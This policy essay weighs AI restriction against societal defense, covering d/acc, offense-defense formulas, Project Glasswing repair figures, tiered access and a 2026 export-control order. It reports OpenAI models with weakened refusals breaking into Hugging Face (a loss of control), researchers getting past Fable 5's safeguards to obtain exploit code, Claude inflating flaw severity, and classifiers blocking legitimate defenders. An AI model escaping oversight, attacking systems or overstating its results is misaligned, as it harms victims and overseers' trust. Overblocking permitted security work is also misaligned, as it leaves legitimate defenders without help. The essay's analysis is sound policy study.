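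Their argument is stronger when the burden is lost freedom. Stockpiling antibiotics and planning how to restart the grid restrict nobody, but DNA screening does restrict people. Kapoor and Narayanan consider government action more "extraordinary" if it responds to harms that have not yet happened, if it restricts people who are not responsible for them, and if it bypasses the normal process of government. They recommend better DNA screening, yet the new American policy has the first two features and arguably the third, since it rests on an executive order. They could reasonably answer that the burden on honest customers is small and that legislation would remove the third problem. But a supporter of identity checks for the most dangerous AI services could defend those checks in almost the same way.

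Resilience has an advantage over restriction when a program only partly succeeds. A hospital with a working generator is safer even if the next hospital has none, whereas a single published model can defeat a restriction for everyone. Partial adoption also helps with most other defense and remedy measures, but much less with DNA screening, which achieves little until most companies take part.

Whether resilience is a workable alternative to restriction therefore depends on why AI is hard to govern. If the reason is that anyone can copy a model's weights, society can still stockpile vaccines and repair software. But if the reason is that governments cannot pass laws, fund agencies or coordinate with one another, the same weakness will hold back resilience. Companies, hospitals and local governments could still do some of the work on their own, but they are unlikely to build a national disease-monitoring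 system.

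## Defensive acceleration and wide access to AI

Many resilience programs depend on money and coordination that governments often fail to provide. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants defenses that rely less on governments. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favor defenders over attackers, preferably ones that no central authority controls. He called the idea d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and developed it in a second essay, *d/acc* (2025).

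A separate and stronger claim than defensive acceleration is that developers should make powerful AI models widely available because defenders will gain more from them than attackers will. Both ideas appeal to people who doubt that anyone can stop AI from spreading, but a person can consistently accept one and reject the other. For example, an air filter protects people from an engineered virus no matter who has access to the best AI models.

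### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin lists defensive technologies in four areas. For physical defense, he favors resilient infrastructure and tools for living without long supply chains, because he expects supply failures to cause most deaths in a nuclear war. For biological defense, he favors air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, masks, cheap tests, and vaccines that people could make locally from published instructions. Cyber defense includes security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, without giving their names. What he calls info-defense covers disputes, such as those over misinformation, where people disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes on Twitter, which shows corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

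Buterin calls a technology offensive if it helps people act against others' interests, and defensive if it helps people protect their own. He admits that some cases are unclear and that a technology's role can change over time. He considers nuclear weapons offensive but nuclear power neutral. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, expects the sorting to be much harder because most technologies have both uses. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine, although nobody would call the vaccine a weapon.

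An AI model that finds software flaws is one of these hard cases. The same search helps a company fix its product and a criminal break into it. We therefore can't use Buterin's test to decide whether to release such a model, because the answer depends on who uses it and how quickly they act on what they find.

Buterin wants defenses decentralized partly because he thinks the people in charge are often dangerous themselves. He blames centralized judgment for the World Health Organization's delay in accepting that COVID-19 spreads through the air. He also thinks that free societies last longer where defense is easy, and credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it keep power in its provinces. Where attack is easy, people may turn to a strong protector who never gives up power. As evidence of public distrust, he cites his own online polls, in which most respondents said they would rather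 delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let one organization monopolize it. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so the polls are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

None of this commits Buterin to wanting everyone to have powerful AI. In *d/acc*, he criticizes supporters of "decentralized AI" who pay too little attention to defense. He argues that spreading power widely leaves a constant risk of catastrophe if attack is easier than defense. In an emergency, he would even back temporarily cutting computing power worldwide.

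### Who would pay

Nielsen likes Buterin's vision but objects that it leaves out the economics. Buterin wrote that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead to the right technologies, but he didn't say how markets should change. Safety is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen's example is the COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

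Some of the money so far has come from philanthropy. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, supports work on airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source. The startup investor Entrepreneur First also has a program for founders called def/acc, which the 80,000 Hours podcast mentioned in its interview with Buterin.

In 2025, Buterin proposed two larger sources of support, one of which is a better way to share out donations. Under quadratic funding, a matching fund rewards projects that attract many donors, but Buterin concedes that this can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then extend those judgments across the whole network of projects that depend on one another. This could direct money to the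 volunteers who maintain widely used code, though the money still has to come from donors.

His other proposal is that the owner or operator of equipment could be liable if an AI system took it over and used it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to secure their systems. This answers Nielsen for large companies, which can afford both security staff and damages. It would do less for a school district that can afford neither, and it would give a vaccine maker no extra profit.

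*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes a more conventional solution, in which the US government would use DARPA and the national laboratories to fund AI systems built specifically to detect and stop attacks. Small utilities, schools and local governments would get tested tools and help installing them. This would reach organizations that liability does not, but it relies on the kind of government program that Kapoor and Narayanan say the United States runs badly.

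### The case for wide access

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes the stronger claim for cybersecurity. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also own the systems under attack, so they can check software with AI before they release it. He expects them to gain more than attackers from new models because they have more room to improve. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization with traditional methods, while defenders are losing and have a strong motive to adopt new tools.

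Saxe thinks restricting hosted models would mainly hurt defenders, because attackers avoid services that monitor their users and can instead download open-weight models that are only months behind and remove the safeguards. He would therefore offer the strongest hosted models widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, mostly because he fears a future in which Chinese-controlled models run commands on servers throughout the democracies. He accepts that the American models would make attackers more capable too.

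The argument from ownership is the best of these, because when a developer finds a flaw before release, nobody has to install a fix. The argument from numbers is weaker, because a hospital's security staff protect only that hospital, while one attacker can try thousands of targets. Defenders benefit from their numbers mainly when they share their work, such as when a software company fixes a flaw for all its customers. Saxe's point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones, who may gain the most from a capable model.

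### Why repair can matter more than discovery

The offense-defense balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw. Suppose defenders find a share d of the flaws in some widely used software, and their fixes reach a share q of the machines that run it. If attackers can exploit everything that remains, then

remaining exposure = 1 − dq.

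If defenders find 90 percent of flaws (d = 0.9) and the fixes reach 50 percent of machines (q = 0.5), 55 percent of the exposure remains. Finding every flaw would lower that only to 50 percent, while keeping discovery at 90 percent and getting the fixes onto 90 percent of machines would lower it to 19 percent. Each extra percentage point of discovery removes q points of exposure, and each extra point of repair removes d points, so raising whichever rate is lower reduces exposure more. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) similarly separates the chance that a patch exists from the share of systems that have adopted it.

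This formula assumes that attackers find every flaw by themselves. In practice they miss some, and a published fix can show them where to look. Let a be the chance that attackers would find a given flaw without help, and assume that they learn about every flaw that defenders fix. Then

remaining exposure = d(1 − q) + (1 − d)a.

The first term covers machines that have not installed a fix, and the second covers flaws that only attackers have found. When a = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. Finding and fixing one more flaw lowers exposure only if a is greater than 1 − q. Otherwise, attackers learn from the fix about a flaw they would probably have missed, and too many machines still lack the fix.

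Wide access to a strong model raises both d and a. In the table's invented figures, d rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and a from 0.2 to 0.6, so defenders gain more than attackers.

| Share of machines that get the fix (q) | Exposure without wide access | Exposure with wide access |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 51% |
| 70% | 22% | 33% |
| 86% | 19% | 19% |
| 100% | 16% | 6% |

Even though defenders gain more in this example, wide access makes things worse unless fixes reach about 86 percent of machines. But if attackers already have a good open-weight model, a is 0.6 either way, and giving defenders access lowers exposure from 58 to 51 percent even when fixes reach only half the machines. Saxe's case for wide access therefore depends heavily on his pessimism about restriction, because the same access could do harm if restriction could keep attackers from getting similar tools.

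Evidence from 2026 suggests that, for much open-source software, fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The figure understates what they will eventually fix, since many reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some patches. But it counts patches as soon as maintainers write them, and users still have to install them.

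Organizations that control their own code did much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Companies using another of Anthropic's models patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they could fix their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Anthropic sells these tools, but its account of the slow repairs does little to promote them.

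Finding more flaws can even slow repair by overwhelming the people who do it. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) simulated a network of 260 systems in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. He compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which separates systems so that a break-in spreads less easily. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, his measure of overall risk was 0.66 with faster repair, 0.83 with segmentation and 0.62 with both. In his summary, Faghani rates segmentation above faster repair for stopping the spread in such networks, but overall risk in these results was lower with faster repair than with segmentation.

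Defenders can also be held back by how quickly they find flaws, not only by how quickly they repair them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that attract more attackers the longer they stay open. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if the attackers' numbers grow more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare capacity to patch them. Equal improvements for attackers and defenders can still break this condition, as in one example where patching kept up but discovery fell behind. The runaway result depends on attackers continuing to attract one another, and it disappears in a second version of the model in which their interest fades.

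### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used AI in its response. An internal system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. Responders then needed to examine a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done.

The responders first tried leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. It helped them finish in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen passwords or other sensitive data left the company.

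Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, whose hacking abilities it had been testing with some of their usual refusals weakened. The incident was therefore a loss of control rather than criminals misusing a published model.

People soon drew broader conclusions from the incident. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Sherman (2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*) argued that a ban on Chinese models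 would have left Hugging Face with only the tools that refused to help.

One incident is enough to show that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to replace hosted ones. It also gives a rough idea of how much a ban might have slowed the defender. If Hugging Face had found no other usable model, the analysis would have taken days instead of hours. That is a serious delay during an attack, though GLM-5.2 neither detected the intrusion nor repaired the damage. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem, says in an article for the security training organization SANS that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

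The incident can't show how often safeguards block defenders, or whether open-weight models prevent more harm than they cause. It also gives little reason to release the most powerful models immediately. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier in cybersecurity but good enough for this job. Hugging Face would have had the same tool under a policy that kept new models private for a few months.

Hosted models could also have helped if the providers had known who was asking, and vetted access programs are meant to give them that information. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house before an attack. Lee gives the same advice and stresses testing the model first, since a security team has little time during an incident to find out what a model can't do.

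### Who has gained more so far

In July 2026, Saxe saw no sudden crisis. Attackers were using AI mostly to improve familiar methods such as phishing and researching their targets. He noted that tools for writing deceptive messages had been available for several years without transforming crime.

The evidence since then is worse for defenders. At the end of August, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack PaperCut, a print-management program used by many schools and offices. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. Ezra and Zhang published in an investment firm's newsletter, but Cosandal and colleagues cite similar figures. The flaws had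 been public for four days, so finding them sooner would have helped these victims only if they had also installed protection sooner.

Attackers also now need less information to get started. In November, Google reported finding a tool that uses AI to turn published patches into working attacks (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier relays a programmer's more troubling finding that his own AI agents could locate a flaw before the public patch came out, knowing only roughly what it was about. In that case q is zero when an attack becomes possible, because there is no fix to install.

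Defenders have also made large gains. Several of Anthropic's partners say they now find flaws more than ten times as fast as before. But these gains are hard to compare with the attackers', since fixing a flaw may prevent a thousand break-ins or none. The benefits have probably been uneven. Companies with their own code and engineers are finding and fixing far more flaws than before. Schools and small offices that rely on other people's patches seem more exposed, because attackers now move faster than these organizations can update their software. Wider access to AI models would do little for them unless someone also helped them install the fixes.

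### Why biology is different

Saxe's best argument does not apply to biology, because nobody can patch the human body before release. A software company can send a fix to a million computers for about as much as it costs to send it to one, but a vaccine maker has to produce and deliver every dose. AI may help scientists design a vaccine, which raises the biological equivalent of d, but q still depends on factories, clinics and people's willingness to take part.

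Almost everything on Buterin's list for biology is a physical product. He imagines people everywhere being able to get locally made vaccines within a month of a pandemic starting, far faster than the COVID-19 rollout. But partial coverage helps more with disease than with software, because an outbreak can shrink without everyone being protected. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once filters, masks and vaccines together prevent more than two-thirds of transmissions.

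Attackers face physical obstacles too, since they need materials and laboratory skill, and DNA screening takes advantage of these needs. But a contagious pathogen copies itself once someone releases it, while masks and vaccines have to be manufactured. A model with expert knowledge of virology could give attackers the skill they lack without increasing defenders' manufacturing capacity. It would help vaccine researchers, but they are few enough for a developer to vet. Nouri's proposal to build a specialized screening model into the DNA synthesis process shows that defensive AI in biology need not involve wide access.

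Nielsen's deepest worry about d/acc concerns "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once someone knew how. Buterin takes comfort in past recoveries from smog and ozone depletion, but those took years of effort, and a recipe for ruin might not leave that much time. If any such recipes exist, Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and d/acc offers no way to prevent their discovery. Someone who shares this worry about engineered pathogens can therefore support Buterin's air filters and vaccines and still want the most capable virology models kept private.

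## Letting defenders use new capabilities first

Restriction and defense can also work in sequence. A developer or government holds back a dangerous capability for a limited time, and defenders use that time to prepare for its spread. Someone who thinks AI can't be contained permanently can still favor this plan, as long as restriction delays the spread by some months and defenders can prepare enough in that time.

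### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. She describes two ways to lengthen it. Researchers can forecast the capability earlier, for instance by running trials that measure how much a model helps people make bioweapons. Developers and governments can delay its spread, mainly by keeping frontier models private. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something close to this, such as a delay of a year or two before open releases.

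The plan succeeds if defenses are in place before the buffer ends. Let F be the time from the forecast to the first model with the capability, L the lag until the capability is widely available, and D the time defenders need. If they start at the forecast, they finish in time when

D ≤ F + L.

Suppose evaluators forecast a new hacking capability three months before the release of the first model that has it, and open-weight models catch up six months after its release. Defenders then have a buffer of nine months. An electricity company that needs 18 months to replace its old control systems would be exposed for the other nine. To close the gap, the company would have to work twice as fast, or someone would have to delay the spread by nine more months. They could also combine the two, for example by finishing in 13 months and delaying the spread by four.

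Nine months is a long delay to get from restriction alone. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls ninefold a year, a control would have to make the work about five times as expensive for every developer willing to publish weights to delay them that long.

A month of earlier warning helps as much as a month of delay only for work that can start without the new model. The electricity company can separate its networks and train its staff as soon as it hears the forecast. But it can't scan its software with a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has only the six-month lag to prepare any defense that relies on the model.

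An early forecast also has no effect until someone acts on it. Toner judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's evaluation of Deep Research, a tool it released in early 2025. Her list of defenses includes DNA screening, but the new US policy on screening will not be fully in force until October 2027, more than two and a half years after Deep Research's release.

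### Access in tiers

Tiered access means giving vetted users, usually defenders, stronger or less restricted models than the public gets. It lets defenders start work while the developer still controls the capability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls the general strategy differential access. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches for AI with hacking skills:

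- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them openly available and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and gives priority to certain defenders.
- **Deny by Default** suits higher-risk capabilities. Only selected defenders get them.

Defenders get some access under every approach. A capability should move toward open access as it spreads, because denying it to honest users achieves little once criminals can download an equivalent.

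Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, began close to Deny by Default. About 50 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, got access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

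On June 9, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model but went to the public with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Defenders whom Anthropic has not vetted therefore get a strong general model that refuses most security work.

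Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company reorganized its vetting into three levels in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards performed on 50 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark.

| Level of access | Intended work | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | General use | 50 |
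| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorized test attacks | 0 |

Specialized Access is the tier above these, for a few organizations with permission to test safety systems. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic can therefore be fairly generous with Defense Access, but a criminal who persuaded Anthropic to grant them Red Team Access would get the model's full capability on tasks like these.

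OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives specially tuned models to vetted security companies, other organizations and independent researchers. *The Defenders Window*, a report from the security vendor LRQA, puts the program's membership in the thousands, compared with roughly 50 firms in Glasswing at its start. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS policy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks within weeks of its announcement. One company's strict vetting gains defenders little time if a rival offers a similar model on easier terms, so the laxest program largely determines how long their head start lasts.

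### What Glasswing found and how much maintainers repaired

The Hacker News reports that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 software flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic, which sells the model, says that only some partners answered its survey and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which is a large extrapolation.

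The best public figures on repair cover only open-source projects. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

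Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and some of these may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws.

The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's itemized public ledger, just 15 of them new since early September. The ledger probably understates the repairs. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. Over the next eight weeks, the dashboard total rose by 208 and the ledger total by 15. But the models produced almost 12,000 new candidates in those weeks, about 57 for every patch added to the dashboard.

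Many of the flaws are also less serious than Claude rated them. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had put 91.5 percent of the flaws in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers had put only 51.3 percent there. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck has found attackers using only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This suggests the unrepaired flaws are less dangerous than one would expect from their number, though attackers may yet find uses for them.

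These figures allow a rough test of the success condition. Two days after the dashboard's update, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had roughly matched Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. By then, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Some were false alarms or trivial, and Kimi may not be able to find them all. Even so, the buffer for this class of capability had ended, or nearly ended, before most of the known repair work in these projects was finished. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models in 6 to 12 months, but Moonshot needed about five.

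### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic had chosen its own tiers, but the US government overrode them on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. The Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

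Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the directive arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic replied that the work was routine and that weaker models could find the same flaws. It said every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the order withheld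 very little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But this is the restricted company's own account, and the letter didn't detail the government's concern.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The order also broke with the department's old view that remote use is not an export. One ground the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

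The government reversed the order in stages. On June 26, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, which restored access for over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30, after 18 days, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

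The restriction was very imprecise, because an order against foreigners also took the models away from Americans, including the defenders for whom Anthropic had built Mythos 5. Better identity checks would have helped only partly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use one without logging in to it. Anthropic would need its customers to check their users too. The government could restore Mythos 5 to some organizations before others partly because Anthropic already had vetted partners. The system of tiers built for defense thus also helped the government restrict access more precisely.

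The episode is more encouraging about reversibility. The government sent a letter and a leading model was switched off worldwide the same day, and users had it back within a day of the withdrawal. Neither would be possible with published weights. The claim that governments can't restrict AI therefore doesn't hold for a hosted model whose developer obeys the law.

But some effects lasted. The stricter classifier stayed in place, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Bove describes a continuing risk that officials could turn the company's models off again. On the day of the second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

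The eighteen-day shutdown also used up about a tenth of a six-month buffer, because developers of open-weight models kept working through it. Glasswing partners could presumably fall back on the older Mythos Preview, so they did not lose all of that time. Still, a government that pauses a hosted model to protect the public should exempt vetted defenders from the start, so that the pause does not shorten their lead.

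### Small defenders and vetting

Under tiered access, AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this role as a new center of power. Large technology firms got access first. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure were less involved. They add that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital might get access and still be unable to afford it.

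Ondrejka (2026) argues in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that access rules bind only defenders. Attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders wait for authorization and procurement. He cites the Hugging Face investigation as an example. He is an executive at a company that sells AI software to the military, and he discloses that the company would benefit from the changes he wants.

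Small defenders can benefit from a program that excludes them, since every school that uses Windows can install Microsoft's fixes. This is a good reason to admit the makers of widely used software first, though schools that never install the fixes won't benefit.

Anthropic has also widened access since June. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can now apply for Defense Access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another way to get access, through security products that run the model in the background. A hospital would get an alert or a suggested patch from a product it already uses, but could not ask the model to write an attack.

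For an organization with few security staff, this is probably more useful than an account of its own. It is also less risky, but anyone can obtain an open-source program's code, and a list of its flaws is valuable to an attacker. Anthropic intends its scanning product for code that customers own, so the protection depends partly on whether anyone checks ownership.

Admitting everyone would end exclusion but defeat the purpose of vetting. Suppose each organization has a 1 percent chance per year that an intruder takes over its account. The chance of at least one takeover in a year is 39 percent with 50 organizations and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need advanced tools, and at that scale takeovers are almost certain. Ondrejka concedes that an intruder can steal a verified user's credentials. Because vetting alone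 can't keep criminals out, a large program also has to limit what each account can do and monitor how people use it.

Skilled defenders at organizations without much influence have the strongest complaint. An independent investigator called in after a break-in, for example, can use a powerful model directly and may need one within hours. Defense Access now covers this kind of work, but defenders have to apply before the emergency.

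### Whether the time is wasted

Judging by the repair figures, defenders seem to waste much of the time they gain. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to check its claims. Delay can even make things worse. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, so others were finding the same flaws while Anthropic’s reports waited in a queue.

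Part of this criticism is unfair. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so patches trail discoveries. Companies that control their own code also tend to patch faster than open-source projects. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Some flaws also don't need a patch. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and often can't interrupt them. The two want AI tools that help operators decide which flaws matter and find other protections for the rest.

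Defenders could also use their head start better. Anthropic's August plan includes $35 million for open-source security, but as credits for using Claude. The credits can cover drafting patches and sorting reports but not paying volunteers to review patches, and The Hacker News cites evidence that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems. Paying reviewers would address the shortage of reviewers more directly. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly treats trusted access as useful when defenders also prioritize quickly and have an effective repair process.

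Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to take on work that AI companies can't do. It would negotiate access for agencies and infrastructure operators, including to cheaper models, and repair the software that agencies write for themselves, which nobody else is in a position to fix. In July the White House launched the Gold Eagle Initiative, in which government and industry coordinate their work on software flaws. These efforts have the same weakness as other resilience programs, because they depend on a government that can organize and pay for them.

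Open-source maintainers are patching too slowly for a longer restriction to give them enough time. At the autumn's rate of about 26 patches a week, they would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws that remained in November. If half were duplicates or false alarms, they would still need about 20 months, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Tripling developers' costs might add six months to the lag of open-weight models in hacking, but the total would still be well under 20 months, so most of the gain has to come from faster patching.

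## Where a verdict does not settle the strategy

The argument that society should defend itself because nobody can restrict AI depends on the unstated premise that the defense will work. Defenders can fall behind even with a head start, as the slow patching of open-source software shows.

Barnett and Scher argue that if many actors, including terrorists, have advanced AI, defensive technology has to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. They call this "a very strong requirement" and doubt that anyone can meet it, though they accept that defense could remove some of the risks. Toner is pessimistic about long-term restriction, but she criticizes opponents of nonproliferation who think it is enough to show that controls would be draconian and ineffective, because the dangerous capability is still coming even if they are right.

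The opposite argument, that governments should restrict AI because they can, omits a premise: that the benefits of restriction outweigh its harms. Those harms can go well beyond lost business. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could help stop bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup, but could also help a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time.

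Suppose a capability would do harm H if it spread freely and nobody prepared for it. Restriction prevents a share s of that harm, and defense prevents a share e of the rest, so

remaining harm = H(1 − s)(1 − e).

A pessimistic verdict means that s is close to zero but implies nothing about e. If e is 0.05, defense might still be the best use of money, but 95 percent of the harm would remain. An optimistic verdict doesn't settle the strategy either. Suppose H is 100 and a control that prevents 60 percent of the harm costs 40 in the same units. Without any defense, the control is worth having because it prevents 60. If a cheap defense already prevents half the harm, the control prevents only another 30, which is less than it costs.

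When people say that nobody can restrict AI, they often mean that nobody can do it without controls a free society would reject. Which controls a society will accept depends on how well its defenses work, since a control that seems intolerable while defenses hold may seem acceptable after they fail. This makes it hard to settle the verdict first and then derive a strategy from it.

### Four combinations

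Restriction may or may not limit a capability's spread, and defense may or may not keep up with it, which gives four possible combinations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is relevant to three of them.

| | Defense can keep up | Defense cannot keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Spread can be limited | A known virus with a good vaccine, if a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA | Nuclear weapons |
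| Spread cannot be limited | Phishing messages written by AI | An imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |

The usual arguments work in only two of these cases. Restriction is the natural choice for nuclear weapons, because only nine states have them, no one outside a state is thought to have obtained one, and Bostrom suspects that protection against them may be impossible. Defense is the natural choice for phishing, because small models can write the messages but filters and staff training can stop many of them. Both strategies would work against the virus, so the choice depends on cost, and a government might reasonably rely on the vaccine even though it could control the DNA. Neither strategy would work well against the imaginary bomb.

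AI as a whole doesn't fit into any one of these cells. Even within hacking, a company that repairs its own code may keep up with attackers, while a school that never installs the fixes won't.

A capability can also move between cells. Expert help with engineering a pathogen resembles the nuclear case as long as it comes only from a few hosted models. If the cost of training such a model keeps falling, that help becomes more like the battery bomb, as in Toner's uranium comparison. But an attacker also needs DNA and laboratory skill, so governments might still be able to limit the weapon after they can no longer limit the model.

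### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's imaginary bomb belongs to an alternative history starting in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make a bomb, Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made researchers wonder why, and scientists abroad would have found the answer anyway. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but only after bombs had destroyed some cities, and people would have hidden some of both materials.

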